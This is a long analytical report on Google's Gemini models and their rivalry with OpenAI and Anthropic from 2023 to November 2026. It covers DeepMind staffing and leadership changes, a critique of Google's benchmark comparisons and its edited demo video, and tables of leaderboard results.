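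DeepMind had been losing other well-known researchers for months. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure program AlphaFold, left for Anthropic in the same week of June that Shazeer left for OpenAI, and two more AlphaFold veterans joined Anthropic. David Silver founded a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first round. Kan and colleagues saw a pattern in which researchers leave Google to found start-ups, raise money from investors that include Google's own venture fund, and spend it on renting chips from Google's cloud. Google thus keeps a share in their success, but the researchers are no longer available to work on Gemini.

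### What insiders blamed

When these changes came, Google had missed its promised June date for Gemini 3.5 Pro and another in July. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro delay deepens doubts over its standing* that by mid-July the delay was convincing some investors and some of Google's own researchers that the company was falling behind in coding.

In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to give coding enough priority. One of them, who said "they dropped the ball a little bit," dated the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was busy protecting its search traffic and trying to beat OpenAI at chat. Meanwhile, its rivals were improving at programming and at agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Programming ability turned out to matter for much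 other work too, because OpenAI and Anthropic built general office tools on the same technology.

Google was late to programming tools, where it had much to gain, probably because a threat to a large business takes up its managers' attention. The company worked hardest on chatbots, where it had the most to lose. This is a better explanation than the replacement effect, which does not easily account for the delay. Google made little money from programming tools, so it had hardly any profit to displace and should have been as keen as a newcomer.

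Two of Cai's sources said that compute was short and that Gemini's many project leaders disagreed about who should get it, which left less for coding. Four sources said that bureaucracy made Google slower to release models than its smaller rivals. Some people outside the company thought Hassabis had different priorities. Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) quoted Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, as saying that Hassabis considered other research, such as models of how the physical world behaves, more important to his long-term goal.

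Exhaustion may have added to Google's staffing problems. Google co-founder Sergey Brin, who had returned to work on AI, told staff in a February 2025 memo that 60 hours a week was the "sweet spot" for productivity. One engineer Nolan interviewed, who had long worked such weeks, said that people burn out. Staff could also hope to get rich by joining OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. Others had political reasons for leaving. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose, and more than 580 employees asked Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a DeepMind safety researcher, resigned over the deal.

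These accounts come from a small number of mostly anonymous people, who spoke at the worst point of a bad year. Google declined to comment on the explanations Cai's sources gave. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company needed to improve at coding and was working on it, but disputed that power was moving from London to California. Google also did not attribute the change of leadership to the delays. Still, people independently told different reporters that Google had neglected coding, and Google admitted it was weak there, so that part is probably true.

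### The case for central control

Google's leaders give a more favourable account of the reorganisations. Pichai wrote in 2024 that the merger had "helped accelerate our Gemini models". Hassabis said in an April 2026 podcast interview that it had got talent from around the company "pushing in one direction", according to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots* (2026). Both men were judging their own decisions, so Gemini 3 Pro is better evidence. It took first place in November 2025, five months after Kavukcuoglu's promotion, and by then he was already in charge of model development, according to five of Cai's sources.

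But Google also neglected coding from the summer of 2025, when Kavukcuoglu was gaining control of Gemini, and fell behind again in 2026, when he was running Gemini. Under much the same structure, Google built the best model in the world and then a model too weak to release on time. Central control may help a company carry out its decisions quickly, including bad decisions about what to work on.

Kan and colleagues wrote two days after the August announcement that Google's chance of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". They considered the possibility that new leaders with a blank slate would do better, and rejected it because they thought the culture was the real problem. Eight weeks after the reorganisation, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon, which matched OpenAI's best model on one index, and four weeks after that Carbon took first place there. (Some people doubted that the scores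 reflected real use, as Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, reported.)

Google recovered too soon after the August changes for them to have caused all of the recovery. When Hassabis announced that he was stepping back, he mentioned good progress on Gemini 4, which Google had already said it was training. The changes could still have affected the last weeks of post-training, the release date and the number of chips available. Senior people in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their disputes with DeepMind over TPUs. A large model takes roughly 6 to 14 months to build, so one that Google started from scratch after 5 August would come out between February and October 2027. That model would be a much better test of the new organisation than Gemini 4.

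## Gemini 1.0 against GPT-4: the first test

Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December 2023, almost seven months after Pichai first named it in public. *Introducing Gemini* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2023) described three sizes. Nano was small enough to run on a phone and came in two versions, with 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters, which Google trained by distillation from the larger models. Pro was the middle size, meant for most everyday uses. Ultra was the largest, and Google based its claim to have overtaken GPT-4 on Ultra alone.

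The public could not use Ultra yet, while Google was still running safety checks on it and refining it with human feedback. A tuned version of Pro began running in Bard on the day of the announcement, in English and in more than 170 countries, and developers got access to Pro a week later. Hsiao's *Bard becomes Gemini* (2024) announced Ultra's release on 8 February 2024 in Gemini Advanced, a $19.99-a-month subscription. Google renamed Bard Gemini the same day. Gemini's ability to handle images and sound, one of its main selling points, also reached users late. In December 2023, Bard with Gemini Pro accepted only text, according to Understanding AI's *Google Gemini and the future of large language models*.

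Google's lag behind GPT-4 depends on which dates one compares:

| Counting from | To Ultra's announcement | To Ultra's release |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's release, 14 March 2023 | 8.8 months | 10.9 months |
| End of GPT-4's training, August 2022 | 15–16 months | 17–18 months |

For users, the relevant gap is the almost eleven months between the two releases. The second row starts from a date in the system card, the safety document that accompanies the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. That row is unfair to Google because it compares OpenAI's newly trained model with Google's finished product. A better comparison would use the date when Google finished pre-training Ultra, which the company has not disclosed. Gemini was still in training on 10 May 2023, and Google had Ultra's test scores by 6 December, so Google finished pre-training between 8 and 16 months after OpenAI.

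### The 90% score

Google's headline result came from the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Ultra scored 90.04%, compared with 86.4% for GPT-4 in Google's chart. Google also called Ultra the first model to outperform human experts on the exam. "Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding", the paper that introduced MMLU, had put expert-level accuracy at 89.8%.

The chart compared scores from two different methods. OpenAI had used five-shot prompting, in which the model sees five sample questions with their answers and then answers the real question directly. For Ultra, Google used a more elaborate method, which *Gemini*, its technical report, calls uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought:

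1. Ask the model to reason its way to an answer, and do this 32 times. The program picks tokens partly at random, so the attempts can end in different answers.
2. Count the answers. If the most common one has a large enough share, use it.
3. Otherwise, ignore all 32 attempts and use the model's most probable answer without any reasoning.

With a threshold of 60%, B becomes the final answer if 24 of the 32 attempts (75%) end in B. If 13 end in B, 11 in C and 8 in D, no answer reaches 60%, and the program uses the direct answer instead. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using questions that did not count towards the final score.

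Google's report also gives results for both models under each method, partly in an appendix:

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Five-shot, direct answer | 83.7% | 86.4% |
| Most probable answer, no reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Majority of 32 reasoned answers | 85.0% | about 87.3% |
| Majority if agreement is high, otherwise direct answer | 90.0% | 87.3% |

GPT-4 leads with the first three methods, including by 2.7 points with five-shot prompting. Ultra leads only with the last, Google's own method, also by 2.7 points. That lead is real, but Google's chart used its best method for Ultra and the standard one for GPT-4, which made the lead look a third larger than it was.

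In the table, a simple majority vote over 32 reasoned attempts raised Ultra's score by only one point over answering without reasoning. Google's combined method, which used the vote when the attempts mostly agreed and the direct answer when they didn't, scored six points above the direct answers and five above the vote. On MMLU's 14,042 test questions, this means the vote got about 840 more questions right than the direct answers when the attempts mostly agreed, but about 700 fewer when they disagreed. Ultra's reasoning was therefore often worse than its direct answer on questions where its attempts disagreed. GPT-4 scored no higher with the combined method than with the majority vote.

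An ordinary user would not have got this benefit, because a chatbot normally writes one answer to a question, while Google's method requires 32 pieces of reasoning and sometimes a direct answer as well. That may be worth the extra computation for a hard problem, but the 90% score is a poor measure of the quality of a typical reply.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, showed that GPT-4 could gain from clever prompting too. Its paper *Steering at the Frontier* reported a score of 90.10%, 0.06 points above Ultra. The researchers used Medprompt, a method they had developed for medical questions, which also combines the answers from several attempts. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five attempts per question and 89.56% with 20. It reached 90.10% after the team added simpler prompts and a rule for choosing between the two sets of answers according to the model's confidence. The work took a couple of days,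 but the final method needed confidence scores that OpenAI did not yet offer to the public.

Neither record means much, because both leads are smaller than the margin of error. On a test of this length, that margin is about half a point either way for a score of 90%. Microsoft led Google by about eight questions, and Ultra led the human experts by about 34.

### The other benchmarks

Google announced that Ultra had beaten the best earlier results on 30 of 32 benchmarks covering text, images, video and speech. The two exceptions were both text benchmarks. The next table shows the main text results other than MMLU, and its last column gives the scores Microsoft reported for GPT-4 in its reply.

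| Benchmark | Task | Ultra | GPT-4 in Google's report | GPT-4 in Microsoft's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 94.4 | 92.0 | 95.3 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 53.2 | 52.9 | 68.4 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard | Varied reasoning tasks | 83.6 | 83.1 | 89.0 |
| HumanEval | Short programs | 74.4 | 67.0 | 87.8 |
| Natural2Code | Short programs, unpublished test | 74.9 | 73.9 | — |
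| DROP | Reading and arithmetic | 82.4 | 80.9 | 83.7 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible ending | 87.8 | 95.3 | — |
| WMT23 | Translation | 74.4 | 73.8 | — |

Google took some of the GPT-4 scores from OpenAI's publications and measured others itself in November 2023. The timing matters because OpenAI had improved GPT-4 since March. Ultra led by 0.3 to 1.0 points on MATH, BIG-Bench-Hard, Natural2Code and WMT23, where Google ran GPT-4 itself. Its biggest lead, 7.4 points on HumanEval, was over OpenAI's figure from March. Ultra led by one point on Natural2Code, a similar programming test that Google wrote and kept off the web.

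Microsoft reported a higher score for GPT-4 than Google did for Ultra on every test Microsoft ran. But Microsoft chose the prompts to suit GPT-4, had no access to Ultra, and wanted GPT-4 to win as much as Google wanted Ultra to. The two GPT-4 scores on MATH differ by 15 points, so Ultra's lead of 0.3 points is not evidence that it was the better model.

Leaked test data makes the comparison harder still. If a benchmark's questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training text, the model scores higher without being more capable. Ultra lost to GPT-4 by 7.5 points on HellaSwag, one of the two tests where it scored lower, but Google warned against relying on this test because some extra training on related websites had raised Ultra's score to 96.0%. Google dropped another test, LAMBADA, because of leaks.

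OpenAI had reported similar problems. It had included part of GSM8K's training questions in GPT-4's pre-training and had accidentally mixed parts of BIG-bench into the training data. OpenAI therefore left BIG-bench out of its own results, but Google tested GPT-4 on the benchmark's hard subset, so GPT-4's score of 83.1 may be too high. On GSM8K, GPT-4 had trained on some of the benchmark's training questions, while Ultra's score came from a majority vote over 32 attempts, so the two scores don't show which model was better at school mathematics.

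New tests are the best guard against leaked test questions. Google used 150 questions from mathematics competitions held in 2022 and 2023. Ultra solved 32% of them and GPT-4 solved 30%, a difference of three questions. Together with Ultra's small leads on Natural2Code and WMT23, this suggests that Ultra was about as good as GPT-4 with text, and possibly slightly better.

Ultra's case was stronger on images. Google compared it with GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts pictures:

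| Benchmark | Task | Ultra | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College-level problems with images | 59.4 | 56.8 |
| TextVQA | Reading text in photographs | 82.3 | 78.0 |
| DocVQA | Questions about scanned documents | 90.9 | 88.4 |
| ChartQA | Questions about charts | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| InfographicVQA | Questions about infographics | 80.3 | 75.1 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 53.0 | 49.9 |
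| AI2D | Science diagrams | 79.5 | 78.2 |
| VQAv2 | Questions about photographs | 77.8 | 77.2 |

Ultra won all eight, by 0.6 to 5.2 points. Google trained Gemini on text and images together from the start, which may explain the result, although Google's tests alone cannot prove it.

Google still overstated some of these results. Its report puts Ultra more than five points ahead of the previous best model on MMMU, but that compares a vote over 32 attempts by Ultra (62.4%) with a single attempt by GPT-4V. With one attempt each, Ultra led by 2.6 points overall but lost to GPT-4V in business and science. Google also counted AI2D and VQAv2 as records, even though PaLI-X, an older Google model with extra training for these tests, had scored higher (81.4% and 86.1%). They are records only if such specialised models are excluded.

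### Independent tests of Gemini Pro

Outsiders could not check Ultra's scores in December, but they could test Pro. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023) compared Pro with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo between 11 and 22 December. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, tested every model on ten datasets with identical prompts, published the code, and switched off Gemini's adjustable safety filters so that refusals would not lower its scores.

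| Test | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five-shot | 65.2 | 67.8 | 80.5 |
| BIG-Bench-Hard | 67.5 | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| GSM8K | 76.4 | 78.0 | 92.7 |
| HumanEval | 59.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| WebArena (tasks on websites) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 14.9 |

Gemini Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on most tasks in English and far below GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo is the fairer comparison because it cost the same as Gemini Pro, while GPT-4 Turbo cost 10 to 15 times as much. Google had meant Pro to compete with GPT-3.5 and reported that Pro was better.

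The results on HumanEval show how Google could reach that conclusion. Its report gives Gemini Pro 67.7% and GPT-3.5 48.1%, a lead of almost 20 points. Akter and colleagues found GPT-3.5 Turbo ahead by almost 15. Their score for Gemini Pro was lower than Google's, but most of the reversal came from GPT-3.5, which scored 26 points higher than in Google's report. Google had used the figure that OpenAI published in March. OpenAI had improved its cheaper model since then, so Google was comparing Gemini Pro with a version that customers no longer used.

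The team also looked for the causes of Gemini Pro's mistakes. On multiple-choice questions, it picked the last option, D, far too often, and the team thought Google might have given it little training on such questions. It did worse on long questions. It was also poor at tracking objects that change hands, such as working out which book each of three friends has after several swaps. Some of these weaknesses look like gaps in post-training, which a developer can fix without training a new base model.

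Gemini Pro did better at translation. It outscored GPT-3.5 Turbo 53.3 to 52.4 in the languages it supported, but across all the languages tested it scored 21.7 to GPT-3.5 Turbo's 40.0. With the safety filters back on, it answered only 28% of MMLU's questions about human sexuality.

These tests were fairer than Google's because every model got the same prompts, but the same prompt can suit one model better than another. Akter and colleagues measured 80.5% for GPT-4 Turbo on MMLU, and Microsoft measured 90.1% for the same model, which its chart labels as the November version of GPT-4. Prompting alone could therefore change a score by almost ten points, several times the disputed difference between Ultra and GPT-4.

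The blind votes on Arena at first matched the study's result. Gemini Pro entered slightly behind GPT-3.5 Turbo, according to The Decoder. Then, on 26 January 2024, Bard appeared in second place with a newer version of Gemini Pro. It ranked behind GPT-4 Turbo but above the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Google releases new Bard Gemini model that is on par with GPT-4* (2024). It was the first model from a company other than OpenAI to rank above a version of GPT-4.

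A few days later, Synthedia's *Google Bard Gets Gemini Pro in 40 Languages* listed GPT-4 Turbo at 1,249 points, Bard at 1,215 and the two older entries for Gemini Pro at 1,122 and 1,114. By Arena's formula, GPT-4 Turbo would have won about 55% of votes against Bard, and Bard about 64% against the weaker of the two older entries. At least in the opinion of Arena's voters, Google had made up most of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in seven weeks.

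There are reasons to discount this result. Bard's rating rested on about 3,000 votes, whereas some versions of GPT-4 had 30,000. Bard could also search the web, which the versions of GPT-4 on the site could not. Google did not explain what it had changed. Jeff Dean called the new model Gemini Pro "scale", which might mean it was bigger, and Synthedia attributed Bard's advantage to tuning for conversation. By this measure, Google took ten and a half months to offer something people liked as much as the original GPT-4, and it did so without Ultra.

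Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leaders, welcomed the result. He said that academic tests leak into training data and that human evaluation was "far superior", although Google had centered its announcement on an academic test seven weeks earlier.

### The demonstration video

Many people learned about Gemini from a six-minute video rather than from benchmarks. In it, a person draws, holds up objects and performs tricks while talking to Gemini, which seems to watch and reply aloud immediately. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*.

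Gemini had neither watched the video nor heard the voice. Google's staff took still images from the footage and sent them to the model with typed prompts. They then combined its written answers with the film and a voice-over. Chen (2023), in *How it's Made*, a post on Google's blog for developers, described the prompts on the day of the launch:

| Scene | What the video seems to show | What Google did |
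|---|---|---|
| Rubber duck | Gemini works out the material after hearing a squeak | Showed a still image and typed that the duck squeaks when squeezed |
| Ball under cups | Gemini follows the ball while a person moves the cups | Typed the starting position, gave two worked examples and showed stills of the swaps |
| Map of the world | Gemini invents a game of guessing countries | Typed the rules, with an example of a right guess and a wrong one |

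Google said in the video's YouTube description that it had reduced the delays and shortened the answers, but did not mention the still images or the typed prompts. When journalists asked, Google confirmed that it had made the video by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". A spokesperson told the BBC that the prompts and outputs were real and that the aim was to show what Gemini could do and inspire developers.

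Google's managers defended the video. *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023) quotes Hsiao, who ran Bard, as calling it "completely real" apart from some shortening. Vinyals made the same argument and posted a recording of himself getting similar answers from images and typed prompts. But one of their colleagues said the video made such results look unrealistically easy to get, and others shared jokes about it, according to The Decoder's *Gemini co-lead Oriol Vinyals addresses criticism of Google Deepmind's staged multimodal demo* (2023).

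The defence is accurate about the answers but leaves out how much of the work people had done. Somebody at Google had chosen the relevant frames, which a system watching live video would have to do itself. The typed prompts supplied other parts of the solution, and in the map game they supplied the game itself. Chen also admitted that Gemini did not always solve the cup puzzle and sometimes got it wrong when two empty cups were swapped. Akter and colleagues found that Gemini Pro had similar trouble with swapped books.

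The video is therefore not evidence either way on whether Google had passed OpenAI. GPT-4V could already answer questions about still images, and the BBC judged that Gemini's abilities looked very similar to GPT-4's once it was clear how Google had made the video. A fast spoken conversation about live video would have been new, but Google did not have that yet.

### Interpretations of the result

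Sceptics concluded in December that Google had caught up only in its published test results. Gemini Ultra, the model it compared with GPT-4, was not yet available, and the model it had released was no better than the free ChatGPT. The Decoder, reporting on the study by Akter and colleagues, wrote that GPT-3.5 was still well ahead of Google. That overstated the gap, which was under four points on most of the tests. The sceptics were right about what people could use that month. Their case became much weaker on 26 January, when Bard passed the older versions of GPT-4 on Arena, and weaker again when Google released Ultra two weeks later.

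Doubt about Ultra's performance never disappeared entirely, because there is little independent evidence of it. Hsiao wrote that outside raters preferred Gemini Advanced to the leading alternatives in blind tests, but she gave no figures and did not name the alternatives. Epoch AI has no score for Ultra. The judgement that Ultra roughly equalled the GPT-4 of March 2023 rests mainly on Google's own tests, adjusted for the ways Google favoured itself.

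Understanding AI speculated that the approach of training ever larger language models might be reaching its limits, since even a company with Google's resources had managed only a small improvement on GPT-4. The article suggested that further progress might need significant changes to help models handle long inputs and reason about abstract ideas.

Gemini was weak evidence for a slowdown, because nobody outside Google knew how much compute Ultra had used, and so they couldn't say what score to expect. If Ultra used about as much as GPT-4, the scaling formula would predict a similar score. Even five times as much compute could easily have raised an exam score by only a few points.

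The best score on the Epoch index has since risen faster than before, but the article was partly right about the cause. The faster progress began with reasoning models, a significant change of the kind the article described. GPT-4.5, which relied on size, soon fell well behind GPT-5.

After Bard's rise on Arena, Romero (2024) took the most optimistic view in *Google Is About to Overtake OpenAI*, that Google had caught up and would soon lead. He was struck that Google had matched GPT-4 with its second-best model, which suggested that Ultra would do better still. Liedtke (2024) reported in *Google banishes Bard chatbot for AI rebrand as Gemini* that on the day Ultra came out, Pichai and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, each insisted that his own company had the best model.

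The claim that Google had matched the original GPT-4 has held up fairly well, which makes the forecast on All-In that Google would beat GPT-4 within six months look better than it did in December. Google's published scores met that deadline, but its product came about two months late. OpenAI had already moved on to GPT-4 Turbo, which stayed ahead of Bard on Arena, and what Romero said was "about to" happen took 14 months on the Epoch index.

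## Who led from 2024 to 2026, in models and in users

On 15 February 2024, one week after releasing Gemini Ultra, Google announced Gemini 1.5 Pro, which it described as about as good as Ultra but cheaper to run. Its main new feature was a much longer context window, the amount of material a model can take in at once. Selected developers could give it a million tokens, enough for about 700,000 words or an hour of video, while OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo could take 128,000 tokens. Long windows require a lot of computation because the model's attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones. In the standard design, ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as many comparisons.

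OpenAI had nothing similar at the time. By November 2026, however, the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also had context windows of about a million tokens, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

### First place in 2024 and 2025

Gemini 1.5 Pro was not the most capable model overall, despite its long context window. The table tracks the contest between Google and OpenAI on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). All the scores come from a single Epoch AI list, so they share one fit of the scale. The newest models on the list date from December 2025.

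| Released | Model | Company | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 February 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.6 |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.3 |
| 20 June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 |
| 12 September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | 135.2 |
| 17 December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.3 |
| 21 January 2025 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | 135.9 |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 144.0 |
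| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 146.8 |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 154.0 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI | 152.0 |

The table leaves out Gemini 1.5 Pro because its score is ambiguous. The same list gives the model 132.3 points and a date of 24 May 2024, which would have put Google first that spring. But the list has only one row for the model, so the score probably includes results from an improved version that Google released in September. Epoch's later data separates the versions, and the May version scores below GPT-4o.

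OpenAI's first reasoning models produced the biggest jump of the period. The full version of o1 scored 14 points higher than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. At the pace of progress before reasoning models, that gain would have taken about two years.

Google matched o1-preview within about four months, with the January 2025 version of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. ("Flash" is Google's name for its smaller, cheaper models.) By then OpenAI had released the full o1 and was six points further ahead. Google closed that gap and took first place nine weeks later with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but OpenAI's o3 passed it after about three weeks.

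Google then released an improved Gemini 2.5 Pro in June 2025, which came within a point of o3. It did not release a stronger model until November. After GPT-5 came out in August, Google was about four points behind.

Gemini 3 Pro ended that wait, scoring 3.7 points more than OpenAI's best model, a lead of about three months at the usual rate of progress. Kan and colleagues later called it arguably the best model in the world at the time, and it prompted Altman's "code red" at OpenAI. It also did well at programming. Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* reported first place on WebDev Arena, where people vote on web pages built by models. It scored 54.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer by typing commands.

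OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Their ranking depends on the version of the index. A more expensive model, GPT-5.2 Pro, is 1.3 points ahead of Gemini 3 Pro in Epoch AI's mid-2026 list. These differences are well within the margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that OpenAI drew level. If GPT-5.2 did end Google's lead, Google had been first for about 45 days in total since GPT-4 came out, 22 in the spring of 2025 and 23 at the end of the year.

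### Google falls behind in 2026

The question of whether Google could catch up within months, first raised in 2023, came up again in 2026. Google had fallen behind other companies despite having far more chips, money and data than they did.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, released on 19 February 2026, was only two weeks behind the best models. Over the next four months, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Google's main release in that period, Gemini 3.5 Flash on 19 May, scored 154.9, slightly less than Gemini 3.1 Pro. By mid-June at least nine models scored higher than Google's best. All nine came from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Google was further behind in a ranking of models than in one of companies.

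Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Gemini 3.5 Pro, expected in June, never came out. Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had quietly cancelled it and released another small model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, to fill the gap. They also repeated industry talk that Gemini 3.5 Pro was only about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. If that was true, releasing it on time would not have helped Google much.

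By then the Chinese company Moonshot had also moved ahead of Google. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) listed the leaders on its Intelligence Index on 24 July as Claude Opus 5 with 61 points, Claude Fable 5 with 60, GPT-5.6 Sol with 59 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 57. Two weeks later, Kan and colleagues ranked Gemini eighth or ninth, depending on how one counts.

The size of Google's decline depends heavily on the test. On the ECI, Gemini 3.1 Pro was about six points, or five months, behind GPT-5.5 Pro. On the Artificial Analysis index, which gives much more weight to long agentic tasks, it scored 30 at the end of September, while GPT-6 Astra scored 53. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a harder successor to the test on which Gemini 3 Pro had done well, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 4% and GPT-6 Astra 59%, according to Artificial Analysis. Google's models could still answer difficult questions. They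 had fallen behind mainly on long tasks, which Google's engineers later said the company had neglected.

### The forecast of 7 August

Kan and colleagues put Google's chance of leading again at zero, partly because of its culture and its sales of chips to competitors. They also argued that most of its best people in reinforcement learning had left, and thought it lacked the conviction needed to build AI that improves itself. They saw the change of leadership as a bad sign for Gemini 4, because they believed a company excited about the model would not have dismissed the people building it.

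They made two other predictions that are easier to check. They did not expect Gemini 4 to reverse the decline, and in a July note to clients they had written that Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) would probably both pass Google by the end of the year.

The evidence for a decline was good but did not justify a probability of zero. First place on the ECI had changed hands 17 times in a little over three years, and Google had held it twice. Google was already training Gemini 4, and outsiders had little idea how good it would be.

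Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September, 54 days after the forecast. Argon matched GPT-6 Astra on the Artificial Analysis index and beat Gemini 3.1 Pro by 23 points. It scored 57% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. Google took just over seven months to get from one large model to the next. In 2023 and 2024, it took almost eleven months after GPT-4's release to offer the public a comparable model. The two periods are not quite equivalent because Google at first released Argon only to a small group of cybersecurity partners.

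Argon did well on benchmarks, but Mills cites a Bloomberg report, based on anonymous sources, that some Google employees had found its performance lacking in internal tests. Google said this was inaccurate. Tulsee Doshi, who runs Gemini products at DeepMind, told Axios that many staff were relying on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems.

### A new index and a new leader

Four weeks after the tie, Artificial Analysis replaced much of its index. It had already revised it on 4 September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that the best models had mastered and added two tests of office work. Scores for the same model therefore moved up and down during the autumn:

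| Model | 3 September | 30 September | 27–28 October | 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | 57 | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | — | 53 | 50 | — |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | — | — | 58 | 59 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | — | — | 59 | 60 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | — | — | — | 62 |

The first column comes from Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Scores are comparable only within a column because the tests changed. The last two columns use the same version, but some scores still differ by a point between them.

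Argon was tied with GPT-6 Astra before the October revision of the index and seven points behind it afterward. Artificial Analysis (2026) had added a test of changes to real software projects and another of scientific research on a computer, which together make up 30% of the new index, and had removed three older tests, including one on long documents. Argon may have been weaker at the new tasks. The old index may also have overstated its ability, since 60% of the new one uses private questions or answers, which developers cannot easily train on. The published scores are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

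The next day, 28 October, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, called the model Google's strongest and stressed cybersecurity and long tasks. It entered the new index in first place with 59 points, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 58 and GPT-6 Astra with 57, all scored on the same version of the index.

Carbon's one-point lead over Opus 5.5 is small, and it comes largely from Carbon usually declining to answer when it would otherwise have to guess. On a test of factual knowledge, Carbon gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it did not get right, compared with 50% for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis. Avoiding wrong guesses counts for 5% of the index, so this difference adds about two points to Carbon's score, more than its whole lead. Out of 100 questions, Carbon gets 58 right and about five wrong, and it declines the rest.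 The scores imply that Opus 5.5 gets about 65 right and 17 wrong. Many users would prefer Carbon's lower error rate, even though it answers fewer questions correctly.

Like Argon, Carbon first went only to selected users. Google opened it to consumers, businesses and developers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 the day before, and it took first place on the index. Google's lead therefore lasted between 12 and 20 days and ended before Carbon was open to everyone.

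Google did not regain the lead on the ECI, even briefly. Argon had reached 166 points, and Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November reported a record 174 for Fable 5.2, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169.

Taken literally, the SemiAnalysis forecast therefore failed on one index and held on the other. But SemiAnalysis had meant that Google was no longer a serious contender, and that was wrong. It admitted this in late November, when Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, "Clearly we were wrong." SemiAnalysis's prediction about Meta and SpaceXAI was failing too, because Carbon was the best model on its own new benchmark from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

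### The order at the end of November 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed it five points above GPT-6 Astra and behind only Fable 5.2. Those top two models also lead the ECI, where they are roughly level. On 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a cheaper model. Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented it in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* as close to the frontier in coding and analysis. It was one of three Gemini 4 models Google released that month, along with Carbon and the smaller Hydrogen, according to EconoTimes' *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (2026).

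Google's position ranged from first to fifth, depending on the measure:

| Measure | First | Second | Google's best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Carbon, third |
| GDPx (specialist work), 26 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, 19.3% | Claude Fable 5.2, 16.4% | Carbon, fifth, 10.9% |
| Arena, overall, 9–15 November | Gemini 4 Carbon, 1,526 | Gemini 4 Argon, 1,522 | Carbon, first |
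| Arena, web pages, 9–15 November | Claude Fable 5.2, 1,838 | Claude Opus 5.5, 1,815 | Carbon, fourth, 1,768 |
| Arena, agents, 9–15 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Carbon, third |

GDPx, SemiAnalysis's own benchmark, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law, biology and software engineering. Kan and colleagues concluded from it that Gemini was still "decisively behind" OpenAI and Anthropic. If every task counts equally, GPT-6.2 Astra completed about 40 and Carbon about 22, a gap too wide to be explained by luck. The gap between Carbon and Neon, which scored 10.1%, is only one or two tasks.

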